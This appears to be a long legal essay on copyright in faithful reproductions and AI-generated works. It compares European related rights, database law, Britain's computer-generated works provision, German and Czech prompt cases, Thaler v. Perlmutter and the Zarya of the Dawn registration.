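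Federal trial judges in Colorado have to apply *Meshwerks*, while a New York judge may find it persuasive or reject it. This matters in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a Colorado case in which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the "product, not process" passage against an artist who used an AI image generator. The judge can still decide how far the rule extends to a picture that does not copy a particular earlier object. Gorsuch could compare Meshwerks's models with real Toyotas and disregard what Toyota had designed, but an AI-generated picture may have no such original.

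## Museum photographs, databases and computer-generated works in Europe

European courts would probably also have denied copyright to Meshwerks's plain models of Toyotas. But European law also has related rights, which are separate from copyright, reward investment or production, and require no creativity. A German museum used one of them to win much the same dispute that Bridgeman had lost in New York. Related rights might also cover some AI outputs that copyright excludes.

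### Free and creative choices

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, set out a general test of originality in *Infopaq* (2009). Infopaq monitored Danish newspapers for business customers by scanning articles and printing each keyword with the five words on either side of it. A newspaper publishers' association discovered the scanning, according to *Eleven words that axed a thousand trees* (2009), a post on the law blog The IPKat. The Court held that copyright could cover even an eleven-word extract if it expressed the author's "own intellectual creation". In a passage reproduced by IPPT (2009), a collection of intellectual property rulings, the Court reasoned that nobody creates the individual words, but that an author can be creative in the "choice, sequence and combination" of those words.

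The Court applied this test to photographs in *Painer* (2011). Eva-Maria Painer had taken portraits of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian girl who was later kidnapped, and newspapers published them without permission after Kampusch escaped. The Court said that a portrait photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting, then the framing and angle, and finally how to develop the picture. These "free and creative choices" can give the portrait a "personal touch". Much the same choices had made Sarony the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde.

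*Football Dataco v. Yahoo* (2012) concerned the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. The leagues had worked hard to decide who would play whom and when, but Virtanen reports that the English appeals court doubted whether this was the right kind of skill. The Court of Justice held that work spent creating the data does not count towards copyright in the database. According to IPPT's (2012) summary, copyright protects a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is an original expression of its author's creative freedom. Labour and skill alone are not enough, as in *Feist*.

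In December 2025, the CJEU ruled on two furniture disputes. A Swedish manufacturer accused the retailer Mio of copying its dining tables, and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller modular system sued the German online shop konektra. According to the Court's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), furniture has to meet the same originality test as any other work. Choices dictated by technical constraints do not count, nor do free choices that fail to show the author's personality by giving the object "a unique appearance". IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) adds that a national court must identify the creative choices and cannot presume that a free choice was creative.

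The test in *Mio/konektra* seems stricter than how some American courts apply *Feist*. In the *Tiger King* dispute, a court using it would have had to explain how the framing of the tripod video reflected the operator's personality. But "personality" is vague, and judges may disagree about it as much as they do about creativity.

### Reconstructing a Latin manuscript

The Court considered a different kind of faithful copy in March 2026. Dan Slușanschi, a Romanian professor, had edited a history of the Ottoman court that Prince Dimitrie Cantemir wrote in Latin in the early eighteenth century. *Originality in Thin Spaces* (Diaconiță, 2026) describes how Slușanschi worked from copies of a manuscript at Harvard, corrected and completed the text to bring it as close as possible to what Cantemir intended, and explained his changes in notes. After his death, a foundation published the whole edition,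 including corrections he had not yet published. It credited him only in footnotes, and his heirs sued.

The defendants argued that a scholar who follows the rules of Latin and tries to recover the words another author intended has no room for creativity. The Court of Justice held that such work can leave room for it, and left the Romanian court to decide whether Slușanschi had made free and creative choices. These could include how he structured the edition and arranged the text in relation to his notes. Any copyright would cover only his own contribution, so anyone could still publish Cantemir's manuscript.

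The IPKat was not convinced that reconstructing someone else's text can show the editor's personality, and would treat it as a technical contribution. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* finds the ruling more persuasive, because an editor facing a damaged passage may have to choose among several plausible readings. But two scholars can disagree about the most likely missing word without either expressing personality. They may weigh the evidence differently, like the editors who estimated used-car values in the Red Book. Slușanschi's explanatory notes are a safer basis for copyright than the words he restored to Cantemir.

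### The Mannheim paintings

The Reiss-Engelhorn Museums in Mannheim own paintings whose copyright has expired. A Wikipedia contributor uploaded 37 pictures of them to Wikimedia Commons, the online library that supplies Wikipedia with images. Lutzi explains in *Digitized images of works in the public domain* that 17 were scans of photographs taken by the museums' photographer. The contributor had taken the other 20 himself during a visit. The museums sued to have all 37 removed.

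They also sued in Berlin over 17 images. In 2016, the court ruled against the Wikimedia Foundation, the American organisation that runs the site, according to Techdirt's *Terrible Ruling In Germany* (2016). The court dismissed the claim against the German Wikimedia association because the association was not legally responsible for the files.

The case against the contributor reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled for the museums on December 20, 2018. The court did not treat the museum photographer's pictures as original works. According to Klimpel (2024), in *Reproduktionsfotografie und Werkschutz*, it protected such photographs only under section 72 of the German copyright act. This related right covers simple photographs, lasts 50 years and does not require an intellectual creation. Germany has protected photographs, including reproductions of art, since 1907, according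 to Petri, in *Kunsthistorische Publikationen und Bildrechte zwischen dem BGH-Urteil zu Museumsfotos (2018)*. The EU directive on how long copyright lasts lets member states protect photographs that are not original.

The contributor argued that photographs which merely reproduce a painting do not meet even this lower threshold. The court replied that the photographer still had to decide on position, distance, angle, lighting and framing. It held that making these choices for technical reasons, with the aim of producing an exact copy, did not rule out "a personal intellectual contribution" (in Lutzi's translation). Judge Kaplan considered similar facts in *Bridgeman*, but American law had no lesser right that he could apply.

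The contributor also argued that the right would let museums keep control of paintings after their copyright had expired. The court answered that section 72 only stops people from copying the photograph, so anyone may still copy the painting itself. This is a weak answer if the museum does not let anyone else photograph the painting. Lutzi acknowledges the problem, but thinks German lawmakers accepted it when they created the right.

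The museums won on the contributor's own 20 photographs because he had broken the contractual terms of his visit by taking and uploading them. The court ordered him to take them down as a form of damages. Lutzi points out that this leaves the museums with only a contractual claim against visitors. That claim does not reach the other users who had already re-uploaded some of the pictures.

Another division of the Federal Court had held that landowners can control the commercial use of photographs taken on their property. That theory might have helped the museums against third parties, but the judges in the Mannheim case declined to say whether it applied to paintings.

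### What Article 14 changed

The European Union reversed the result for the 17 scans a few months later. Under Article 14 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), once the copyright in a work of visual art has expired, a reproduction of it gets neither copyright nor a related right unless the reproduction is itself original. The IPKat's *DSM Directive Series #3* (2019) notes that this provision was missing from the original proposal and was added quite late. Keller, who welcomed it on behalf of Communia, an association that defends the public domain, described it as a response to museums that claimed rights in such reproductions. Spanish museums, for example, had claimed copyright over paintings by Dutch masters who had been dead for 350 years.

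Germany implemented Article 14 in section 68 of its copyright act, so a photographer who takes an accurate picture of an old painting no longer gets the section 72 right. Europeana's *Article 14 and the public domain* stresses that the article applies to any material resulting from a reproduction, so it would also cover an accurate three-dimensional scan of an old statue.

The rule covers only visual art, so a photograph of an old letter or musical score could still have a related right in Germany. It also has no provision on contracts, so a museum can still ban photography and sue a visitor who breaks the ban. The Mannheim museums would probably lose on the 17 scans today but could still win on the 20 photographs.

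### Obtaining data and creating it

The EU also protects lists of facts through a related right. Under the 1996 database directive, someone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of them. Neither the facts nor their arrangement has to be creative. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

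The Court of Justice narrowed this right in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board organised British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, jockeys and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, used some of this information, including the names of the horses in each race, on its betting website. The Board argued that its spending gave it control over the data.

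The Court distinguished obtaining data from creating it. Obtaining means finding existing information and collecting it in a database. The Board had created its list of runners by deciding which horses would be in each race, so that cost did not count. The cost of checking the entries while drawing up the list did not count either. On the same day, the Court applied this reasoning to football fixtures, and the leagues later claimed copyright instead in *Football Dataco*.

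The distinction makes sense for organisations that produce data as a by-product. The Board had to decide which horses would run to hold a race, so it would have made the lists even without a database right. It was also the only possible source of the lists, so a right in them would have kept others from using information they could not find elsewhere. Rural would probably have had the same problem in Europe, because it had assigned the telephone numbers itself.

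Suppose a company spends €200,000 having a language model write 50,000 records of imaginary patients, to sell as data for testing hospital software. No court has decided such a case, but under *British Horseracing Board* the company has created the records rather than obtained them, so the €200,000 does not count towards the investment needed for a database right. If the company later pays doctors to check the finished collection, or builds a search system for it, that separate investment could give it the right. Otherwise a competitor who gets hold of the file without agreeing to a contract could probably copy it.

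A second company spends the same amount using AI to collect dosage information from 50,000 published medicine leaflets. The information already exists, so this counts as obtaining data. The company could have a database right even though software did almost all the collecting, because the right depends on who made the investment.

A dataset in which a model adds labels to existing material is harder to classify. A model that marks which of a million photographs contain a cat arguably records something that was already there, but if it gives each photograph a beauty score from 1 to 10, the score did not exist before. Many useful datasets fall between these examples, and a company may find it hard to show which part of its spending went on collecting data and which on creating it.

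The by-product argument is also weaker for the first company than for the Board. The company makes the imaginary records to sell them, so it may not make them if competitors can copy them immediately. That is a reason to reconsider the rule, but AI has also made such data cheaper to produce, so the company may need less protection to recover its costs.

### Britain's originality test

Britain kept the EU's originality test after leaving the Union. British courts had traditionally asked whether an author had used enough skill, labour and judgement. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal confirmed that this is no longer the test. The case concerned the on-screen charts of an options-trading program. Lord Justice Arnold held that the trial judge had used the old standard, but that the charts were still original because their designer had made some creative choices in laying them out.

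He added that the charts had only narrow protection because they showed little creativity, so only a close copy would infringe. But *Mio/konektra* later held that, under EU law, the degree of originality is irrelevant to infringement. British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

*THJ* weakens the barrister's opinion on which the Museum Copyright Group had relied, because skill is no longer enough for copyright, although the case did not involve museums. Britain did not adopt Article 14 and has no equivalent of Germany's section 72, so a British museum's claim to copyright in such a photograph depends on originality.

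### Works without a human author

British copyright law can protect literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who makes the arrangements necessary for creating such a work as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Lord Young, the minister responsible for the bill, called it the world's first copyright law to try to deal specifically with AI. He wanted companies to invest in AI with confidence. The government of the time had weather maps, statistical data and the outputs of expert systems in mind.

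The UK Government now thinks that the "author" of a picture from a general-purpose AI system will usually be the user who entered the prompt, but this is not certain. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), a case about a video game, an English judge held that the person who had designed and programmed the game, not the player who pressed the buttons, had made the arrangements for the pictures on the screen. A user who writes a long prompt contributes more than that player did, but the company that trained the model also did much of what was necessary to create the picture.

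A more basic problem is that section 9(3) applies only to original works, which under the test in *THJ* must reflect their author's personality and creative choices. A work with no human author has no personality to reflect. The contradiction was less serious in 1988, when courts looked for skill and labour, because setting up a computer to draw a weather map could take plenty of both.

One way to avoid the contradiction would be to ask whether the work would have been original if a person had made it. Gemini's picture of the cat would easily pass. But this would replace the current test, and two identical pictures, one made by a person and one by a computer, would qualify for different reasons. The UK Government thinks a court is unlikely to decide that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but admits that its meaning is unclear.

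In March 2026, the UK Government proposed to remove the protection for computer-generated works unless evidence of its value emerges, and to keep monitoring its use. The law firm RPC described removal as likely in its *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. Section 9(3) stays in force until Parliament repeals it.

In the UK Government's public consultation, 78% of those who answered this part of the online survey opposed keeping the current protection. This figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because many responses came from the creative industries and repeated template letters. AI companies hardly defended the provision, which is better evidence for repeal. OpenAI said repeal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs. The United States and China also attract more AI investment than Britain, though neither has such a law.

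Repeal would not remove every right in AI outputs. British law protects sound recordings and films as investments, so a recording of birdsong gets similar protection to a recording of music. The UK Government says this protection also covers recordings and films generated by AI. A company could still stop others from copying its AI-generated recording of a song, even if the tune and lyrics had no copyright. An AI-generated picture or article would have no such protection.

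### Pictures from prompts in Prague and Munich

In Prague, a man sued a law firm that had copied a picture from his website to its own. He said he had asked an AI system for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only their hands showing. The IPKat (2024) identifies the system as OpenAI's DALL-E and calls the judgment one of the first of its kind in Europe.

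The Municipal Court in Prague (Městský soud v Praze) dismissed the claim on October 11, 2023, mainly because the man had not proved that he wrote the prompt or that the picture came from it. The judge had warned him that he needed evidence, but he offered only his own statement. The judge added that the picture was not a work in any case, because the man had not personally created it, and that the prompt was at most a theme or an idea. This remark was not necessary to the decision, although people often cite the case for it. The judge did not consider whether a more detailed prompt could make a difference.

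A Munich court examined the prompts much more closely in February 2026. A man had used an AI system to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them. The two had argued about whether AI products can have copyright, and the judge suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) held that an AI picture can be the user's work if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output. None of the three logos met this standard:

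- For a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, the man had written only two lines, asking for a simple but unusual logo for a website where people could read legislation.
- For an envelope in front of a building with columns, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of it was general, such as a request for a "modern, minimal" design, and it let the system choose among waves, rays, circles and other shapes.
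- For a handshake with a bell, he had picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes. He specified the skin colour of each hand and asked the system to make one hand more feminine and the bell "look more artistic".

The man compared his repeated corrections to a sculptor's gradual carving, but the judge thought the prompts were more like instructions to a designer. The judge also gave no weight to the time spent writing them or the fee for a premium version of the system, which follows from *Football Dataco*. Mondaq's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* suggests that the man might have done better under Britain's old skill-and-labour test.

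The judge was probably right about the result, but his standard is open to question. The Court of Justice does not require an author's choices to dominate the whole of a work. Slușanschi could own his contribution to Cantemir's history even if most of the words were Cantemir's. Similarly, a user who contributed one creative feature to an AI picture could have copyright in that feature alone. But giving two hands different skin colours to represent diversity is close to an idea, and the system decided how to draw them.

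Diaconiță expects human originality in AI-assisted works to lie increasingly in selecting, refining and organising material. The Munich judge accepted that selection might help when combined with other creative influence, but held that choosing one of several suggestions is not enough. Neither position binds other European courts, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on when an AI output is the user's own work.

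An AI image based on someone else's photograph may infringe the photographer's rights even if the user has no rights in the image. In April 2026, an appeals court in Düsseldorf considered an AI image based on a photograph of a dog under water. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* reports that such an image does not automatically infringe copyright in the photograph. Under *Mio/konektra*, the photographer has to show that the image reproduces creative elements of the photograph in a recognisable way. A dog swimming under water is not a creative element, but a distinctive combination of angle and lighting could be.

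### Does the German photograph right cover AI images?

Section 72 looks like a possible way around the Munich ruling. It covers photographs and products made in a similar way, and the threshold for protection is low. Lutzi, in *Digitalisate klassischer Gemälde*, explains that the section rewards technical work and includes snapshots. A user who spent an hour refining a realistic AI picture might therefore expect protection too.

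The main objection is that an AI picture may look like a photograph but is not made like one. A camera records light from something in front of it, which an image generator does not do. The user also does not normally make the decisions about position, distance and lighting that the Federal Court relied on in the Mannheim case. The user can ask for a low angle, but the system works out how the scene looks from there.

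The Munich judge wrote that a product made entirely by software gets neither copyright nor a related right. He took this from a legal commentary and did not discuss the photograph right in section 72, because the man had claimed copyright in the logos as works of applied art. Even so, the statement fits the purpose of the photograph right. A photographer who uses AI to sharpen a photograph would keep the right in it, but the right would not cover a background that the AI added.

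A user could print an AI picture and photograph the print. The photograph might qualify for protection under section 72, because Article 14 covers only copies of works whose copyright has expired, and a picture made entirely by AI never had copyright. But this protection would only stop people from copying the photograph, so anyone with the original AI file could still use that file.

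## A picture with no human author: Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025)

American law has no equivalent of Germany's photograph right or Britain's section 9(3), so an AI-generated picture has copyright only if it has a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by asking the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture that he said his machine had made by itself. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. Earlier disputes over what programs produce were mostly between a program's owners and its users.

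### The computer as a typewriter

Kaminstein asked in the 1960s whether the computer merely assists a human author, but he did not say how to tell. In 1974, Congress gave the problem to the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Its *Final Report*, published in 1978, concluded that existing law was adequate and that Congress did not need to act.

CONTU called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what a person directs it to do. It therefore considered the computer's user the author, as long as that person put at least minimal creative effort into producing the work. Writing the program did not make someone the author of its output, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of the novel. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, had written to CONTU about machines that might create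 works independently, but CONTU considered that possibility too speculative to address yet.

Both sides of today's debate can quote CONTU. A person who types a prompt is using a computer, but CONTU assumed that the computer adds nothing of its own, and nobody directed Gemini to give the cat a human hand. A footnote about the Copyright Office's practice in the 1970s is more helpful. When people applied to register music composed with a computer, the Office asked how they had made it and registered it only if they had exercised enough control. The Office asks much the same question about AI today.

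### Who did the lion's share?

Program owners have sometimes claimed copyright in their programs' output. Michael Drosnin's bestseller *The Bible Code* (1997) described predictions supposedly hidden in the Hebrew Bible, which researchers find by picking out letters at equal intervals. The letters of the name Yitzhak Rabin, for example, appear 4,772 letters apart. The company Torah Soft sold a program that displayed the text as a grid, so that users could see which other words crossed the name. Rabin's name crossed the phrase "assassin will assassinate". Drosnin printed about 100 of these grids without permission, and Torah Soft sued.

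In *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001), Judge Scheindlin held that Drosnin was not the author of the grids. He had typed only a word or a short phrase, so the program had done "the lion's share of the work". She contrasted this with computer art programs, whose users often supply most of the creativity.

Torah Soft lost anyway, because nothing original in the grids came from its program or database. The words came from the Bible, and other researchers had already used grids. The company had replaced some letters in the names of God with symbols such as asterisks, because Jewish law forbids forming those names where someone is likely to delete them. Scheindlin considered this a functional change that the company's Orthodox customers required. Neither the user nor the program's owner had a copyright in the grids.

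The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the "lion's share" test in 2017 but did not adopt it. The case concerned a program that turns users' data into drawings of steel parts for buildings. A contractor in China used an unauthorised copy to make drawings, which the American company Unigate sold. Judge Hawkins (2017), in *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc*, assumed without deciding that the copyright in a program can extend to its output. The program's owner still lost its claim to the drawings, because it had no evidence that the program did most of the work of creating them or that the user's part was marginal.

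A San Francisco company called Rearden then tried the argument against Disney and other film studios. Its software records an actor's facial movements in three dimensions so that animators can transfer them to a character such as the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*. Rearden said the studios had used a stolen version. At a hearing that Courthouse News reported, Rearden's lawyer argued that the software did the lion's share of the work by carrying out trillions of programmed instructions. The studios' lawyer replied that Adobe and Microsoft could then claim every picture made in Photoshop and every document written in Word. He said the creativity in the Beast's face came from the actor, Dan Stevens.

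Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the copyright claims in 2018. Rearden later sued over the villain Thanos in two *Avengers* films. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden LLC v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2023) reports that Rearden acknowledged that the directors did most of the creative work in facial capture, and the court held that the software's output files were not copyrightable expression.

Rearden's figure of trillions of instructions measured how much the software calculated, not how much of the expression came from it. The figure has the same weakness as the hours Meshwerks spent on each car.

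Under *Torah Soft*, an AI company that claimed copyright in its users' pictures would have to show that the user contributed very little and that the picture reproduced something original that its employees had put into the program. It could probably show the first if the user had typed only five words. Scheindlin stressed that the same search always produced the same grid. An image generator repeats a picture only if the user fixes the seed, and even then nobody at the company designed the picture.

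### Thaler's application

In May 2019, Thaler applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had invented, as its author and himself as its owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and did not claim to have made it, either as the programmer or as the user. The Copyright Office, citing the Oscar Wilde case, refused the application because no human had created the work.

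Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", and he argued that court opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not determine whether computer-generated works have copyright. The Office's Review Board gave its final refusal in February 2022. Thaler sued, but the trial court ruled against him in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

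Thaler appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost again in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett wrote for all three judges that the Copyright Act requires a human being to have authored the work "in the first instance".

AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* attributes such rulings to the view that only humans can truly create. This fits the trial court's opinion, which put human creativity at the core of copyright, better than it fits Millett's. She wrote that the Creativity Machine "made a picture", and she considered what Congress meant by "author", not whether the machine had been creative.

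### Widows, signatures and nationality

The Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at what other provisions assume about authors. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, but a machine cannot own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After an author dies, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end earlier transfers of the copyright. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. Copyright protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or home country. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own and repair.

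Thaler relied on a modern dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". Millett answered that "author" cannot mean a machine, because the Act refers to an author's widow and a machine cannot have one.

Millett did not treat any one of these provisions as a test of authorship. Authors need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books even though the law did not let them own the copyright. Some of the provisions are also weak evidence that an author must be human. Millett thought the fixed terms for certain works, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, roughly matched a human life, but hardly anyone lives for 120 years.

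The best objection to this reading is that companies can be authors, and they have no widows either. When an employee creates something as part of the job, the Act says that the employer "is considered the author". Millett thought "considered" was the important word, because it passes the rights in a human author's work to the employer. The fixed terms strengthen this argument. Congress wrote a special rule on how long an employer's copyright lasts, because an employer may never die, but it wrote no such rule for machines.

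Thaler also claimed to be the machine's employer. The Review Board answered that he had no contract with the machine, and Millett held that a work made for an employer still needs a human creator.

Millett's second main reason was the Copyright Office's practice. By 1973, its manual required a work to "owe its origin to a human agent", and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act in 1976. She inferred that Congress had accepted the Office's meaning. She also quoted CONTU's final report, which came out two years after the Act but, she thought, reflected what people believed when Congress passed it. This is good evidence that lawmakers in 1976 thought of computers as tools, but it is little help in working out what they would have wanted for machines they did not expect to exist.

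The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If it does, Congress cannot give copyright to a machine's work by amending the Act, just as it cannot restore sweat-of-the-brow protection after *Feist*. If only the Act requires a human author, Congress can change the rule.

### The argument Thaler gave up

In the trial court, Thaler argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and was therefore the author himself. The court refused to consider this because it contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office. On appeal, his opening brief challenged that refusal in a single sentence, which Millett considered too little to preserve the argument.

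We therefore do not know whether Thaler would have won if he had named himself as the author and described what he did. Building the machine would probably not have been enough, since CONTU treated writing a program as separate from creating the work the program produces. A better argument would have been that he chose the machine's instructions for this picture, but he had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously.

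Millett explained that works made with AI can have copyright if the author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the human authorship rule will have little practical effect, because an applicant can name that person instead of the machine.

This reads too much into the sentence, which covers who could be an author but not how much that person must contribute. Millett noted that the Copyright Office had refused some applications that did name a human, and wrote that disputes over how much AI had contributed were "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case. An applicant who knowingly hides the AI's role also risks being unable to use the registration certificate in court.

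### What the Supreme Court's refusal settles

In October 2025, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked on his behalf whether an AI system's output can be copyrighted without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. This wording allowed for an indirect contribution, such as owning or building the machine.

The government's lawyers urged the Court not to take the case. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, argued that Thaler's own statements had reduced it to one narrow question, whether a machine can be an author. Thaler also claimed that he owned the picture because he owned the machine. They pointed out that the Act separates owning an object from owning the copyright in it. Thaler might own a print the machine produced, but copyright in the picture would still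 require an author. The owners of the London photographic business lost the cricketers' case for a similar reason.

Thaler had also argued that the ruling conflicted with cases protecting photographs. The government answered that nobody in those cases had named the camera as the sole author. Thaler also cited *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), in which the Supreme Court disregarded a designer's methods and looked only at how people perceive the finished article. This resembles Gorsuch's "product, not the process" remark in *Meshwerks*. But *Star Athletica* was about whether a decorative feature can be separated from a useful object such as a piece of clothing. A judge can often tell that by looking at the object, but can't tell who made a picture by looking at it.

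On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended Thaler's attempt to register the picture through this lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, and federal trial judges in Washington have to follow it.

The Supreme Court can refuse to hear a case without agreeing with the ruling. The justices often choose cases to resolve disagreements between appeals courts, and there was no disagreement here. The Seventh Circuit had already held in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit had refused to treat an animal as an author. Another appeals court could still reach a different result without contradicting the Supreme Court.

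One group that filed a brief had complained that the Court's "continued silence" was no longer helpful, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). But Thaler's case would have been a poor way to settle how much users have to contribute, the question that matters to most of them, because he had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed anything creative. JD Supra's *Cert. Denied, But One Thing is Cert-ain* suggests that *Allen v. Perlmutter* may provide more clarity, and advises people who use generative AI to keep records of their creative contributions.

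### The Copyright Office's three groups

The Copyright Office set out its general approach in January 2025, two months before the D.C. Circuit ruled. About half of the more than 10,000 comments it had received on AI and copyright discussed whether outputs can have copyright. The Office reports that the vast majority of these commenters thought existing law was adequate and that nobody should have copyright in material generated wholly by AI. They disagreed about outputs to which a person had contributed something.

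The Office concluded that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright, so a novelist who has a program correct her spelling keeps her rights in the whole book. It also concluded that material generated entirely by AI and material over which a person had too little control have no copyright. When a work mixes human and AI contributions, copyright covers only what the person created. If a songwriter writes the lyrics and an AI system composes the tune, anyone may use the tune, but the lyrics belong to the songwriter.

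The Office decides case by case on works that mix human and AI material. It may recognise human authorship in a person's own work that remains visible in an output, or in a creative arrangement of AI material, but it does not consider prompts alone enough with the systems generally available in 2025. Using AI does not usually prevent registration. Sauer and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the Office registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025.

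The line between assisting a person and replacing one is harder to apply than the three groups suggest. If the novelist asks a program to make a dull paragraph livelier, it may correct two words or write five new sentences. Because the same request could produce either assistance or wholly generated text, the Office would have to compare the paragraph before and after, and most writers do not keep records of both versions.

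Courts may also disagree with the Office's report. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the Office's long-standing interpretation of "author", but said that judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

### Should anyone own autonomous works?

The best argument for protecting works like Thaler's is the same as the main objection to *Feist*. People have to build the system, pay for the computing and publish the results, and fewer may do so if competitors can copy those results immediately.

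Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives. She allowed that future ones might, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left that problem to Congress. This does not address Thaler's concern about the incentives of the people who make and use AI. She also replied that these people can still get copyright in works they make with AI's help, which may help a designer who edits AI pictures but not someone whose system works alone.

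The purpose of copyright is a reason not to protect pictures that have no human author. In the Supreme Court's words, copyright is meant to encourage "works that others might reproduce more cheaply". A novelist may spend three years on a book that a rival could copy in a minute. If a system makes a picture in seconds, a rival saves very little by copying it instead of generating another. Protection would also burden everyone else. A company could generate a million pictures, claim a copyright lasting decades in each, and threaten artists whose work happened to look similar. Some people told the Copyright Office that a flood of AI outputs would weaken the incentives for humans to create.

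This reply is weaker when the output is expensive to produce. Suppose a studio spends $2 million on computing to have an AI system write and animate a whole film, and no person makes any creative choices. A rival could copy the finished film for almost nothing, so the studio would have less reason to make it, much like a company that spends heavily on compiling a database. Congress could give the studio a way to recover its investment without treating the machine as an author. Britain already protects films and sound recordings in this way, including AI-generated ones. A short-term right against copying the film would solve most of the studio's problem, while leaving cheaply made pictures and texts free for everyone.

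Another argument for protection is that the present rule encourages people to lie. Copyright arises without registration, so a person who passes off a machine's picture as his own may never have to prove he made it. This is a serious practical problem, but courts already have to determine who made a work when a copy looks exactly like the original. Giving copyright to every AI output would remove the reason to lie only because it would give such people the copyright they now lie to get.

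Congress would also have to decide who owns the autonomous work. The programmer, the machine's owner and the person who started the machine could each claim ownership, and they may be different people. Thaler was all three, so his case did not raise the problem that makes section 9(3) uncertain in Britain.

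## Selecting and arranging AI pictures: Zarya of the Dawn and A Single Piece of American Cheese

Thaler told the Copyright Office that no person had contributed anything creative to his picture. Other applicants have claimed only that they selected and arranged material that an AI system generated. They rely on the law of compilations. Under *Feist*, a compiler can own an original selection and arrangement of facts that nobody owns, and the applicants argue that the same should be true of pictures that nobody owns.

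The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites a 1997 Ninth Circuit decision that applied this rule to a book whose words supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings". Copyright covered the human selection and arrangement of the revelations, but not the revelations themselves.

The law professor Pamela Samuelson notes that the Office's 2012 policy on compilations excludes some creative arrangements, such as those of yoga poses. Arrangements of AI pictures avoid this problem because copyright covers books of pictures as a kind of work, but not exercise routines.

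### The comic book

In September 2022, Kris Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, an eighteen-page comic book about a young woman. Kashtanova had written the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, and cropped and arranged them into panels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*. The Copyright Office registered the book, and Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram.

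The Office then learned from press accounts how Kashtanova had made the pictures. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* reports that the Office threatened in October to cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that a human had authored the book. Kashtanova's lawyers argued that Midjourney was merely a tool, which would have made Kashtanova the author of every picture. As a fallback, they argued that the book was a compilation.

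In February 2023, the Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second. It cancelled the original registration because the application had not excluded the AI material, and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* records that the new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI-generated artwork. Kashtanova therefore has an ordinary copyright in the words and a thin one in how the words and pictures are selected and arranged. Other people may print one of Midjourney's portraits of Zarya on a T-shirt, but they need her permission to reprint a page with its captions.

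Kashtanova had also edited some of the pictures in Photoshop. Manatt explains that the Office considered the changes to Zarya's mouth and lips too minor for copyright. The plastic toy bank didn't qualify for the same reason. More extensive edits could qualify, but even if Kashtanova had completely redrawn the mouth, others could still copy the rest of the face.

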